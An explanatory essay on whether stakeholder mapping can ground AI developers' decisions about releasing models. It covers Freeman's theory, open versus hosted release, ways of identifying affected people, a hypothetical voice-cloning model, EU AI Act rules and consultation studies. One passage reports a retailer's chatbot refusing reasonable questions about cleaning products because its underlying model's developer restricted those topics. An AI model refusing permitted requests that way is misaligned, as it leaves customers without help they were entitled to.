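# Stakeholder mapping as a basis for AI developers' release and deployment policies

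## What is stakeholder analysis, and what must a release policy decide?

Stakeholder analysis is a method from business management. An organisation facing a decision lists the people and groups the decision affects, works out what each stands to gain or lose, and uses the result to choose how to act. The list is called a stakeholder map, and it records what each group has at stake and what influence it has. Corporate planners developed the method in the 1960s, and writers on business ethics and technology design later adopted it.

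A release policy is a developer's set of rules on whether, when, to whom, in what form and under what conditions it makes an AI model available, and on when it withdraws access. Companies such as OpenAI and Meta, which build large models that write text and computer code, face these decisions with each new system. The decisions also affect people who never use the models. Someone who doesn't know that a model exists can lose their savings to a fraud it helped to write. Stakeholder analysis starts by identifying whom a decision affects, so it seems a natural basis for release policy. Whether it can serve as one depends on what a stakeholder map contains and how much a release policy must decide.

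### Who counts as a stakeholder

The word "stakeholder" first appeared in the management literature in 1963, in an internal memorandum at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). SRI's planners wanted to challenge the idea that managers answer only to stockholders. They used the word for the groups without whose support an organisation would cease to exist, and listed shareowners, employees, customers, suppliers, lenders and society.

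Freeman and Reed (1983), in *Stockholders and Stakeholders*, thought this list both too general and too exclusive to guide strategy, and proposed two definitions. In the wide sense, a stakeholder is any identifiable group or individual who can affect the achievement of an organisation's objectives or is affected by it. This includes protest groups, competitors and government agencies. In the narrow sense, a stakeholder is any identifiable group or individual on whom the organisation depends for its survival, which limits the term to employees, certain suppliers, important customers and a few others. Freeman and Reed preferred the wide sense for planning, because a hostile group can wreck a firm's plans even if the firm does not depend on it.

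Freeman (1984) popularized the idea in *Strategic Management*, defining a stakeholder as anyone who "can affect or is affected by the achievement of the organization's objectives". He admitted that the second half of the definition needs a defence, because it includes people who have no power over the company. His defence was prudential. Groups that could do nothing to a firm twenty years earlier had since gained the power to hurt it, largely because the firm had ignored its effects on them, so a sensible manager pays attention to such groups early.

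This defence counts powerless people because they may one day have power. Freeman added that, in practice, managers must be willing to ignore groups with little or no impact on the corporation for the time being. If a stranger uses an image generator to put a woman's face into a faked sexual image, the wide definition includes her as a stakeholder. But in practice managers would leave her out unless a lawyer, a journalist or a legislator took up her case.

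Later scholars have not agreed on a definition. Miles's systematic review found 593 different interpretations in 885 definitions and concluded that scholars should debate where the boundary lies and stop hoping for a universal wording. Freeman's own definition has also varied. *Stakeholder Theory*, a handbook chapter he co-wrote with Phillips, Barney and colleagues, describes business as a set of relationships among groups that have a legitimate interest in the firm and on whom the firm depends. Read strictly, that description excludes the person in the faked image.

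Applying stakeholder theory to AI, by contrast, widens the group of people who count as stakeholders. In *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) observe that researchers who apply the theory to AI treat the system as if it were the firm, with obligations to anyone who can affect it or be affected by it. They then ask whether a public-facing system makes everyone a stakeholder. Facts about a model don't determine which definition of a stakeholder to use. Depending on that choice, a map for the same model might list its paying customers and a few regulators, or the population of the world.

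### From a list to a response

Stakeholder analysis usually has five steps: list the groups, state their interests, assess their influence, prioritize them, and choose a response to each. Freeman illustrated the early steps with a large American company that he disguised as XYZ.

XYZ's executives began with broad categories such as customers, government and unions. Freeman complained that most attempts at stakeholder analysis stop there. The analyst has to name the particular agency, union or customer segment, because a broad category cannot negotiate or sue. When the executives stated each group's interests, they found differences that the categories had hidden. One customer segment used a lot of the product and wanted small improvements at little extra cost. Another used very little, but needed it critically and had no substitute. One consumer group worried about how XYZ's decisions affected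 elderly people, while another worried about safety. The groups also overlapped. XYZ discovered that one of its own unions was a large donor to a consumer group that was pressing a government agency to regulate the company more closely.

Freeman used a grid to assess influence. One side sorts groups by their kind of stake, from ownership through a market relationship to a mere interest in what the firm does. The other sorts them by their kind of power, which may be a vote, money or political pressure. He warned that managers can misread both stakes and power. A utility he called DEF could not understand why a consumer group opposed a rate change that would cost the group nothing. The group objected because nobody had told it about the change before DEF filed its case. DEF's managers had recorded the group's stake as economic, but the group believed it had a right to a say.

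The method is least developed at the fourth step. Freeman and Reed's procedure assesses stakeholders' relative importance to the firm, scoring each group on how far it could help the corporation reach its objectives and how far it could prevent the corporation from doing so. Later work on salience, the priority that managers give to a group's claims, added other criteria. In his 1984 book, Freeman raises the question of whether all stakeholders have an equally legitimate claim on the corporation's resources, but deliberately sets it aside.

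### Describing, advising and owing

A sentence such as "developers should take account of the people their models affect" can be a prediction, business advice or a moral claim. Donaldson and Preston (1995), in *The Stakeholder Theory of the Corporation*, sorted the literature along these lines. Writers use stakeholder theory descriptively to report how firms behave, instrumentally to argue that attending to stakeholders helps a firm succeed, and normatively to say what a firm owes them. Donaldson and Preston argued that these three uses require different kinds of evidence and argument.

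The distinction matters for release decisions. Suppose a study found that developers who consult artists before releasing an image generator face fewer lawsuits. That would be a reason to advise developers to consult artists, but it would not show that they owe artists a consultation, and the advice would no longer hold if artists could not afford to sue. Evidence that most developers consult artists would show even less about what developers ought to do.

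Freeman's book is mostly advice. He wrote that he was more certain of the conditional claim that managers must take stakeholders into account if they want to be effective than of the unconditional claim that one ought to communicate with critics. Donaldson and Preston held that the moral claim is the foundation of the theory. As TheorizeIt's *Stakeholder theory* summarizes their position, a group's interests make it a stakeholder, and all such interests have value in themselves. In practice, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Shareholders vs. Stakeholders Debate*, this view requires a firm to consider everyone's interests even where doing so reduces its profit, whereas a firm run for its shareholders may treat other groups as means to profit.

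*Triadic Stakeholder Theory Revisited*, a later reply, argues that the three theses are not distinctly descriptive, instrumental and normative, and that the normative one has little moral substance. The second objection is more damaging for anyone who hopes to derive a policy from the theory. Under the normative thesis, every interest has value in itself, so a developer may not simply disregard the person in the faked image. But the thesis doesn't specify how much her interest weighs against that of a million users who enjoy the product.

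### What a developer has to settle

A release policy has to give definite answers to at least eight questions.

| Choice | What the developer settles |
|---|---|
| Whether | Release the model at all, or keep it inside the company |
| When | At once, after further testing, or in stages |
| To whom | The public, paying customers, vetted researchers or named organisations |
| Form | Open weights, or access to a model on the developer's own servers |
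| Safeguards | Which requests the system refuses, and what filters and usage limits apply |
| Price | Free use, a subscription, a charge by volume, or credits for some groups |
| Monitoring | What use the developer records and looks at |
| Withdrawal | What leads it to cut off a user or retire the model |

The fourth choice involves a model's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that training produces. Whoever has the weights can run the model. In an open-weights release, anyone can download them. Under hosted access, the developer keeps the weights, and users reach the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests.

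*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) was an early attempt to order these options, based on systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022. It sorts releases into six levels, from least to most open: fully closed, staged, hosted, API access, downloadable, and fully open, where the developer also shares components such as the training data. More open releases make a system easier for outsiders to study and audit and leave power less concentrated in a few companies, but they give the developer less control over misuse.

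One of the cases behind the gradient is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in four sizes over nine months in 2019, from smaller to larger, studying possible harms between the stages. Stability AI, a British start-up, planned a similar staged release for its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, offering hosted access first and holding back the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days. Solaiman also found that developers, especially large companies, grew more closed after GPT-2, while language models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to stay towards the open end of the gradient.

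The gradient is a good record of those years, but it is weaker as a guide to decisions because it puts several of the eight choices on a single line. "Staged" describes timing and "downloadable" describes form, and a developer can combine them. Solaiman treated who may have access as a separate question and noted that restricting a downloadable model to approved users is unreliable because they can pass the files on.

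*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release, which determines whether a component of a system is available, from access, which is whether people can do anything with it. In this account, access depends on resources (hardware, hosting and running costs), technical usability (interfaces and the ability to adapt the model) and utility (for example, whether the documentation is good enough for research).

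Their comparison of four models from early 2025 illustrates the difference. Meta had published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, but running it on one's own machines took at least eight specialised processors at about $25,000 each, or about $200,000 before the cost of servers. For DeepSeek v3, an open-weights model from China, the processors cost about $256,000. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had closed weights, but customers could query them for $10 and $3 respectively per million tokens (fragments of text) of input. For a university department without a computing budget, the closed models were more accessible in this respect. The contrast has limits, since users could also rent machines in the cloud or buy hosted access to Llama, and the authors warn that such costs fluctuate heavily.

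The same paper shows why access is hard to optimise. A simple chat window lets people who cannot program use a model, whether they are doctors or fraudsters. Free credits help poorly funded researchers, but malicious actors can use them too. Solaiman and colleagues set out such benefits and risks component by component so that developers and policymakers can weigh them, but offer no formula for doing so.

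A developer also cannot make the eight choices one at a time, because the choice of form constrains most of the others. With a hosted model, the developer can watch for abuse, limit the rate of requests and block accounts. Once it publishes the weights, users can strip out the safeguards and run the model unobserved, and what they pay depends on hardware and hosting companies. The developer can no longer withdraw the model either, because it cannot recall files from other people's computers. Two of Freeman's examples of good corporate conduct were product recalls: Procter & Gamble took its Rely tampons off the market after reports linking them to toxic shock syndrome, and Johnson & Johnson recalled Extra-Strength Tylenol after someone had poisoned capsules. A developer can do something similar with a hosted model by shutting it down.

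### When a map generates a policy

A stakeholder map generates a release policy only if it settles these choices without a further premise. The test has to be this strict because a developer can easily draw a map, write a policy, and then present the policy as the result of the map.

Two developers can have identical stakeholder maps and still adopt opposite release policies, because they follow different rules about harm and proof, which the maps do not contain. Suppose each has a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. On both maps, security researchers gain from open weights because they can examine their clients' systems in private, small firms gain from a low price, investors want revenue, and hospitals with old computers stand to lose if criminals get the model. The first developer holds that it must never expose bystanders to serious harm that it could not later stop,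 so it hosts the model, vets its users and monitors them. The second holds that it should release the model unless someone can show that it adds to the harm existing tools already make possible, so it publishes the weights.

No instruction follows from facts alone, so every stakeholder map would fail a test that allowed no value premise. The test should therefore allow the minimal premise included in the moral form of stakeholder analysis, that every listed interest counts for something. With that premise, a map can settle cases where an option helps some groups and harms none, which may include giving users notice before changing a hosted model. But the premise is not enough to settle cases where interests conflict, and the choice between open weights and hosted access nearly always involves a conflict.

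The more substantive premises to look for are a ranking rule that determines whose claims prevail, a legal duty, a commercial aim, and a capability threshold. A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which a developer's safety policy requires more safeguards or restricts release. Freeman's original method explicitly includes a ranking rule, since it ranks groups by their effect on the organisation's objectives. A developer that follows it will arrive at a policy that serves its own objectives, whatever they are, and Phillips and colleagues still list the proper objective of a firm among stakeholder theory's open questions.

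The test is to hold the map fixed, change the suspected premise and check which of the eight answers change. The result can be partial, since a map might settle the question of notice to users but leave the form of release undecided.

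## How are the people affected by an AI release identified?

A developer has to identify the people affected by a release before it can weigh their claims. It can go through a checklist of roles, follow the supply chain from data to final product, work backwards from possible harms, or ask each group it has found to name others. These methods produce different lists for the same model.

### Checklists of roles

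A checklist is the quickest way to identify the people an AI release affects. Writers on technology design divide the people on it into direct stakeholders, who use a system, and indirect stakeholders, who never use it but are affected by it. If a company uses a program to rank job applicants, the company's recruiters are direct stakeholders and the applicants are indirect ones.

Standard checklists cover recruiters much better than applicants. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, 2026) uses two such checklists. The short one has five roles: developers, designers, decision-makers, end users and regulators. The long one has about thirty, based on a risk framework from the US standards institute NIST, and adds data curators, auditors, lawyers, procurement teams, clinicians, judges, journalists and others. Almost everyone on the long list builds, buys,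 runs, studies or supervises AI. It includes judges and clinicians but not defendants or patients. The short list defines end users as people who interact with the system or are affected by it, so it puts recruiters and applicants in the same category.

*ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2026), a framework for anticipating harm from biased systems, separates active stakeholders, who specify, build, deploy or operate a system, from passive stakeholders, who are affected by it without contributing to it. The passive group includes the people about whom a system makes decisions, vulnerable groups and local communities. The analyst then fills in an "ethical matrix" with stakeholders in the rows, faults such as unrepresentative training data in the columns, and possible harms in the cells. For a hiring tool trained on data from too few older workers, the cell for older applicants might read "lost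 job opportunities". An empty cell shows the analyst a question that nobody has considered, but only for a group already listed in the matrix.

Workers are easy to list as stakeholders while their employer needs them. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of company law, discusses whether employees' stake in a firm shrinks or disappears as AI takes over their work, or whether the board's obligations to them should grow instead. The narrow definition of a stakeholder covers only those the firm needs in order to survive, so workers lose their stake once AI replaces them. For example, an audiobook publisher that switched to synthetic narrators would no longer depend on its human ones, so they would drop off its list when they lost their income. A developer that wants to keep such workers on its list has to use the wide definition.

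### Following the supply chain

An AI product usually combines work from several firms. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman et al., 2025) sorts the participants into six roles: infrastructure providers, which supply chips and computing; data providers; model providers; intermediaries, which offer services such as data labelling; firms that offer the product to users; and users and consumers. One company may fill several roles. The paper leaves out regulators, who can intervene in the chain but are not part of it.

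This method is good at tracing how one firm's choice affects another firm's customers. In one example, a retailer buys a customer-service chatbot that refuses to answer reasonable questions about cleaning products or BB guns, because the underlying model's developer had restricted those topics for everyone. A checklist would record the retailer as a customer and trace the effects no further. The chain also helps show who could fix a problem, which is often unclear. Hopkins and colleagues describe harmed people being passed between support desks while each firm blames another.

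The chain is less useful for identifying affected people at its two ends. At the start, the data providers are mostly platforms and companies that assemble datasets, so a person who once posted a recording of herself has no role of her own. At the other end, the six roles stop at users and consumers. Hopkins and colleagues cover people beyond these roles in a separate table of nine mechanisms of harm, including false content and data scraping. Under false content, they discuss callers who use a synthetic voice to report a bomb in a school or hospital, which the police then close. The pupils and patients have no role in the chain that produced the voice. A developer that publishes open weights also can no longer observe most of the chain.

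### Working back from harms

*Not My Voice!* (2024), a study of speech generators, identifies affected people by looking at who was harmed in past incidents. It distinguishes four ways a speech generator can affect someone. People can be its subject, when it makes them appear to say words they never said or takes their voice. They can interact with it and be deceived. They can suffer from it without any contact, for instance by losing income or reputation. Or it can exclude them, for example by erasing or stereotyping the way they speak.

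The paper found no incidents in which anyone had created a speech generator in order to cause harm. A developer that listed only the people its product was meant for could therefore have missed many of those harmed. The classification also makes it harder to separate direct from indirect stakeholders. A man who answers a call from a cloned voice interacts with the system's output, but he did not choose to use it and may not know it exists. For a release policy, he belongs with the indirect stakeholders because the developer cannot reach him through an account, contract or warning screen.

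Incident records include only what people noticed and reported, so they miss new kinds of harm. They also leave out most of the people who would benefit from a release, such as someone who would gain a great deal from a speech generator and loses that chance if the developer withholds it. A developer that used only these records would have a good account of the reasons against releasing the model but almost none of the reasons for it.

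### Snowballing

Snowballing lets the list grow from the people already on it. Zhou and colleagues automate it with a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots. They give the LLM a short list of roles and a description of the product. For each role in turn, they ask it to answer as that stakeholder and name others whom the system significantly affects or who have influence over it. They add the answers to the list and repeat:

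S(t+1) = S(t) ∪ all proposals made in round t

Here S(t) is the list after t rounds, and ∪ combines the old list with the new proposals. Suppose a developer of a voice-copying model starts with S(0) = {developer, user, regulator}. In the first round, the simulated user might propose the person whose voice they copy, and the simulated regulator might propose banks. S(1) then has five members. In the next round, the simulated bank might add its account holders, and the simulated copied person might add relatives who could receive a fake call.

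To avoid listing synonyms as separate roles, the program converts each role into numbers that represent its meaning and merges two roles if their similarity reaches a set threshold. If the threshold is too low, the program could merge "voice actor" with "person whose voice a user copies", even though the actor may want to sell copies of her voice and the other person may not want any made. The program stops when a round adds no new roles or when it reaches a maximum number of rounds.

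Zhou and colleagues tested their method on AI companion chatbots. They turned each role on the list into a simulated stakeholder and linked them in a network, so that each one read the risks its neighbours had raised before adding more. They compared the resulting risks with 244 that 45 AI practitioners had come up with from scratch in eight workshops. Five outside experts scored the risks, and the researchers converted the scores to a five-point scale.

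| Method | Combined quality | Novelty |
|---|---|---|
| One LLM, asked as an expert | 3.29 | 2.32 |
| Several simulated stakeholders, no designed network | 3.72 | 2.98 |
| Network, fixed list of 5 roles | 3.19 | 2.36 |
| Network, fixed list of about 30 roles | 3.73 | 3.12 |
| Network, snowballing from 5 roles | 3.99 | 3.48 |
| Network, snowballing from about 30 roles | 3.94 | 3.42 |

The scores suggest that the length of the list of roles mattered more than the "small-world" network credited in the paper's title, in which tight clusters of similar roles are joined by a few long links. With only five fixed roles, the network did no better than a single LLM. Expanding the list from those five roles by snowballing raised novelty by 1.12 points. When the snowballed list was used with both networks, replacing a random network with a small-world one raised novelty by only 0.26. Starting from five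 roles scored 0.06 higher than starting from thirty, which is too small a difference to show that a short starting list is better.

Many of the most novel risks came from roles that connect otherwise separate groups. The experts gave the top novelty score to the simulated parent's concern about unhealthy reliance on the chatbot at the expense of real relationships. They gave the lowest score to the simulated product manager's concern that the chatbot would not fit existing infrastructure. The five-role list does not include parents or any similar role.

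In a second test, 40 young chatbot users, most from non-Western backgrounds, worked in 11 teams to trace the consequences of companion chatbots. Five teams started from a report of risks that the practitioners had written, and six from a report of the same number of risks that the simulation had produced. The teams given the simulation's report identified 21.1 risks on average, compared with 15.6 for the other teams. Both groups averaged 5.2 immediate consequences per team, so the whole difference was in knock-on effects. The teams given the simulation's report also found more social, economic and environmental risks (5.6 against 2.4), but slightly fewer about privacy and security (1.0 against 1.5). The sample was small, and all the teams discussed the same product.

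These results support snowballing as a way to start a discussion, but they don't show that it finds everyone, because the researchers scored the risks and never checked the list of stakeholders against an independent one. In the nearest thing to a test of completeness, only 108 of the practitioners' 244 risks (44%) matched any that the systems had generated. A round that adds nobody new doesn't show that the list is complete, because the LLM may never propose a group that its training data rarely mention, however many rounds it runs. Zhou and colleagues warn that simulated stakeholders can be caricatures of marginalised communities, and that nobody should submit the simulations' output to auditors or regulators in place of evidence from real people.

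### A map for a voice-copying model

The map below combines the methods for a hypothetical model that can copy anyone's voice from a few seconds of audio and use it to read any text aloud. The entries are a first draft, drafted by hand, and a developer would have to check them with the groups concerned.

| Group | Stake | Could gain | Could lose | Influence on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
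| Users | Direct | Cheap narration, or dubbing in their own voice | Access, if the developer restricts or withdraws the model | High, if they pay |
| People who have lost their speech | Direct | A synthetic voice that sounds like their own | The chance of one, if the developer withholds the model | Low alone, higher through clinics and charities |
| Voice actors | Direct or indirect | Fees for licensed copies | Work, and control over their voices | Moderate, through unions and lawsuits |
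| People whose voices others copy | Indirect | Usually nothing | Reputation, and control over what they seem to say | Low, unless they are famous |
| Fraud victims | Indirect | Nothing | Savings, and trust in calls from relatives | Low, since few will know which model the caller used |
| Banks that authenticate by voice | Indirect | Little | A convenient security check, and money spent on fraud | High, through regulators and industry bodies |
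| Children who will grow up with the technology | Direct or indirect, later | Tools for learning and communication | The ability to rely on a familiar voice | None of their own |

A checklist would have produced little beyond the first row. Reviewing incidents identifies the people whose voices are copied and the victims of fraud. Tracing the consequences further adds the banks. Hopkins and colleagues note that voice cloning threatens the customers of banks that verify identity by voice. They add that a clone might contact the bank more often than the real customer does, until the bank's system learns to treat the clone as genuine and the customer as the impostor. That customer belongs on the map even if no money is taken from the account.

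People who have lost their speech are the easiest group to miss when identifying who a voice-cloning model affects. They do not supply the model, no incident involves them, and they may be a tiny share of the developer's users. Their interest is also hard to separate from the danger to everyone else. Someone who lost their voice to illness and has only an old voicemail recording of it needs a model that works from a few seconds of audio, but so does a fraudster who has a stranger's voicemail greeting.

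Some of the children in the last row are alive now, and their parents can speak for them, but others are future people who do not yet exist. The people in the row for copied voices are unidentifiable, meaning that the developer can describe them but cannot name them when it makes the release decision.

Several rows also need splitting, in line with Freeman's advice to replace broad categories with particular groups. For example, a politician with hours of speeches online and a shop assistant with one video face different risks and have very different means of complaining. One person can also appear in several rows. A voice actor may use the model to record faster, lose a job to it, and find her voice in an advertisement she never agreed to. The map records all three interests but does not show how much each should count.

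### What the law asks

A developer deciding whether to release a voice-copying model in the European Union does not have to use any of the methods on this list. The closest requirement in the EU's AI Act is Article 27, under which certain deployers (organisations that use an AI system in their work) must list the affected groups in writing.

The text, which the European Commission's *Article 27* page reproduces, covers two sets of deployers. Public bodies and private firms that provide public services must assess most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as education and welfare benefits, though not critical infrastructure. Any organisation must do so if it uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price their life or health insurance. Before first using the system, the deployer has to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment that describes:

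- how it will use the system, for how long and how often;
- the categories of people and groups likely to be affected in that specific context;
- the specific risks of harm to them;
- how people will oversee the system, and what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

The deployer then sends the results to the market surveillance authority and updates the assessment if the facts change. It may rely on an assessment the system's provider has already made, but Article 27 does not require the provider to make one. The article also does not require the deployer to speak to anyone on the list.

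This leaves a large gap for the voice-copying model. If a public welfare office built the model into a system that decides benefit claims, the office would have to list the claimants. But the developer could publish the weights without listing anyone under Article 27, and no assessment would cover the people defrauded with copied voices, because the fraudsters would not carry one out. Among other provisions that apply to the developer, Article 50 requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio to mark it so that machines can detect it. This protects listeners without requiring the developer to find out who they are.

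Article 27 does not apply yet because the EU postponed it in the AI Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the rules on Annex III systems. A guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, *Digital Omnibus AI*, specifies that the new date covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 27 is in Section 3. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) confirms that the delay applies to deployers as well as providers.

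Some assessments may happen even later, or never. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a critical analysis by a network of digital rights groups, notes that systems already on the market before December 2027 may be exempt from the high-risk duties unless someone substantially modifies them, while public authorities' systems have a separate deadline of August 2030. EDRi also objects to a provision that lets deployers reuse parts of their data protection assessments. It worries that deployers will stop there and consider only the people whose data they process. The assessment could then leave out a claimant wrongly refused a benefit because of the system's design.

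### The list depends on the options

The people affected depend on which release the developer chooses, so the developer cannot complete a list of them first and then use it to choose. Every method so far assumes that the developer already knows which release it is mapping. If it keeps the voice-copying model inside the company, nobody loses money to it, and people who have lost their speech lose a possible benefit. If it offers the model only to speech clinics, the map gains therapists and patients. If it publishes the weights, the map has to include almost anyone whose voice has been recorded.

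Political theorists know this problem from debates about democracy. The all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it (Fung and Gray, 2024, *The All-Affected Principle*). Goodin's *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* argues that this is circular, because whom a decision affects depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who gets to vote. His solution was to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. According to Fung and Gray, he concluded that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them.

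Who is affected depends on which options are considered, but this circularity is less damaging for a developer than for a democracy. A developer already has the power to decide, so it doesn't need the list of affected people to determine who decides. It can write down its options, map the people affected by each one and combine the results. The problem returns if those people can suggest options too. A speech clinic might propose a version that copies a patient's voice only when a therapist is present, which would involve people and costs the developer had not considered. The practical answer is to redo the map whenever a serious new option appears and treat it as provisional until the decision is made.

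As long as open weights remain an option, however, combining the maps produces a list close to the population of the world. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that Goodin's broad reading of the principle is the only coherent one, but that it makes the principle useless for its original purpose of setting the boundaries of a decision-making group. A developer that accepts the broad reading has the same problem, because a list of everyone doesn't help it choose whom to consult.

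A developer can shorten the list by setting a threshold. Fung and Gray describe versions of the principle that count any interest a decision might touch, and narrower ones that count only fundamental or especially important interests. They also describe giving people influence in proportion to how much a decision affects them. For the voice-copying model, a developer might include anyone with more than a remote chance of losing their savings, and leave out people who would merely find synthetic voices annoying. That would be sensible, but the developer can't derive the threshold from the model's technical specifications. Deciding whose stakes are large enough to list is a value judgement, and the developer makes it before anyone ranks the claims. The map therefore already fails the standard that it should settle a release policy without a further premise.

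*Defining the demos* (2012) rejects giving a vote to everyone with an interest. It argues that democracy is about people acting together, so only agents can take part, and some beings with interests are not agents. It suggests asking what a decision-maker may do rather than who should decide. On this view, the developer's first task would be to work out whether it may expose people to impersonation at all. It would still need to know that those people exist, but it would no longer have to give each of them a say in the decision.

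### Whether an AI system can be a stakeholder

The wide definition may also include things that are not people. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* considers whether a company should count its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, as stakeholders. The paper finds that AI fits Freeman's definition on its face, because a company's objectives affect how it trains and deploys an agent, and the agent's work affects whether the company meets those objectives. It also says that a stakeholder need not be human or have legal status. Directors must already consider the environment under the UK's Companies Act 2006, though the environment has neither feelings nor legal personality. The paper calls these ideas speculative and accepts that current AI is not sentient.

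The argument is weakest on what it means to be affected. A company's objectives affect its delivery vans by determining how far the company drives them and when it scraps them, but nobody lists the vans as stakeholders. Freeman's definition refers to groups and individuals, and Donaldson and Preston hold that having interests is what makes someone a stakeholder. Concern for the environment can rest on the people and animals that depend on it, but an AI system would need interests of its own to be a stakeholder. Whether any system has them is a disputed question about minds, which a definition from management theory can't settle.

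The paper suggests that an agent's interests might be to carry out its tasks effectively for the company, with suitable human oversight, maintenance and audits. It predicts that these interests would align closely with shareholders' interest in efficiency and profit. If so, listing the agent would count the owners' interests twice and could add another party whose interests oppose those of employees. A system that could suffer would be different, because its interests might conflict with the developer's, for example over whether to retire it. A developer can map the stakeholders of the voice-copying model without settling whether it could suffer. Unless there is evidence that the model has experiences, a row for it would only repeat the developer's interest in its use.

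## Are the people identified consulted, and does it change anything?

Under official guidance on AI, developers should involve the people their systems affect, but in practice they mostly involve users and customers, even when they know a system will affect others. OpenAI and Anthropic have surveyed the public, but they asked how a model should behave, or how people feel about AI in general. In these surveys, neither company asked whether, when or in what form to release a particular model.

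### Whom practitioners involve

Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared the guidance with what practitioners do. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including the OECD, the World Health Organization and Amnesty International, and excluded company documents. Of these organisations, 26 recommended involving stakeholders to shift decision-making power towards affected people. The same number expected developers to learn more about the setting where people would use a system, and 22 expected them to foresee more risks. Fewer mentioned public understanding and trust (16) or outside scrutiny (15).

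The researchers then surveyed 130 AI practitioners, mostly about one system each had worked on, and interviewed ten of them. In the survey, 28% said their system affected the general public, but only 4% had involved the public in its development. 32% said it affected people who did not use it, and 11% had involved such people. About 36 respondents reported an effect on the public and about five had involved the public, so at least 31 or so knew of an effect on the public but had not involved it.

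Those 31 already knew whom they were leaving out, so better ways of identifying affected people, such as the checklists and snowballing described earlier, would not have helped them. Kallina and colleagues also tested whether practitioners were more likely to involve a group they expected the system to affect, and found no significant difference for users, affected non-users or the public. Only about five respondents involved the public, so that test could easily have missed a real difference, and the raw gap is stronger evidence.

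Practitioners' reasons for involving people help explain it. The most common were to understand stakeholders' needs (58%) and concerns (52%) and to make the product easier to use (48%). Only 11% wanted to give affected people agency. When asked who decided which stakeholders to involve, 44% named the development team, 35% named senior executives, 35% named the legal department, and only 14% named someone responsible for ethics.

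When people are consulted matters as much as who is consulted. The most common methods were tests of a prototype (42%) and of usability (41%), which usually come after a company has decided what the product is for. None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's objectives together with its intended users or affected non-users. The first question in a release policy is whether the product should exist. The closest any interviewee came to consulting on that was asking outsiders whether an objective management had set was worth pursuing, which three had done.

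Some interviewees learned about harms but could not get anyone to act. One told Kallina and colleagues that he had found significant risks to a vulnerable group, and that his managers cared only about bad publicity. He also described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". Eight of the ten interviewees said what they learned from stakeholders could conflict with their organisation's commercial interests.

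The sample has serious limits. The researchers recruited 99 of the 130 respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the rest through their own online networks. Prolific could not select AI practitioners directly, so the researchers filtered for related skills and relied on respondents to report their own experience. Most respondents were men (82%) and most lived in Europe (84%), and a quarter had worked on AI for less than a year. About two-thirds of their systems were for use inside an organisation. The figures therefore apply better to ordinary commercial software than to the release of a large model by a company such as OpenAI.

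Kallina and colleagues argue that the true gap may be wider, because people interested in stakeholder involvement were more likely to answer. This bias plausibly has that effect, but the other biases could skew the figures in either direction.

### Informed, consenting and able to influence the result

Practitioners can involve people without giving them any influence. Ajmani and colleagues adapt Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder of citizen participation to describe meaningful participation as three rungs, each of which requires the ones below it. On the first, informedness, people know enough to decide whether to take part. On the second, consent, they can agree or refuse without coercion. On the third, agency, they can shape the outcome and the terms on which they take part.

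They developed the ladder alongside interviews with twelve people: three researchers, three developers, three activists and three data workers, who produce, label or moderate the data that companies use to train models. Several data workers were stuck on the lower rungs. Sabrina (all names are pseudonyms) was a volunteer moderator on a website whose text companies use to train language models. She was informed but had not consented, and could refuse only by leaving a community she cared about. Fiona, a paid moderator, had consented after seeing sample material, but her employer then gave her gruesome videos of the war in her home country.

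Falen's experience was much better. She used her clinical training to label therapy sessions for a mental-health company, and could turn down a distressing session and ask for another. But the right she described covered her own tasks, which is different from having a say in what the company releases.

The interviews show clearly how people end up without influence, but not how often this happens. Ajmani and colleagues recruited through researchers' chat groups, activists' mailing lists and moderators' forums, where people with complaints are probably easier to find. They also limited the study to people who influence AI systems in some way, which leaves out, for example, a pensioner who never supplied any data but loses money to a scam that uses a copied voice.

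For the hypothetical voice-copying model, most of the people on the map would not reach even the first rung. A developer cannot inform a woman that a stranger will copy her voice next year if it does not know who she is. It can meaningfully consult voice actors or patients who have lost their speech, but it cannot get consent from everyone whose voice is on the internet. Ajmani and colleagues accept that informing people and getting their consent become very hard at this scale.

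### OpenAI's survey on model behaviour

In August 2025, OpenAI published a survey on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports about 1,000 participants in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. They had to read English but could write in their own language. OpenAI sought variety in age, gender, race, education and use of AI. It did not report recruiting people by how its models affect them, so an illustrator who had lost work to AI or a victim of AI-written fraud would have taken part only by chance.

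OpenAI gave each participant between five and twenty prompts on subjects where reasonable people might disagree, with four possible responses to each. Participants ranked the responses, explained their choices, and rated criteria for a good answer, but they did not comment on the Model Spec itself. OpenAI then had one of its own models rank the same responses by applying the Model Spec. On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time.

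That figure is probably weaker evidence of public support for the Model Spec than it seems. As OpenAI acknowledges, the model doing the ranking had already been trained on data about human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the rules. Some of the agreement may come from that training. OpenAI also chose the prompts, which limited what participants could object to.

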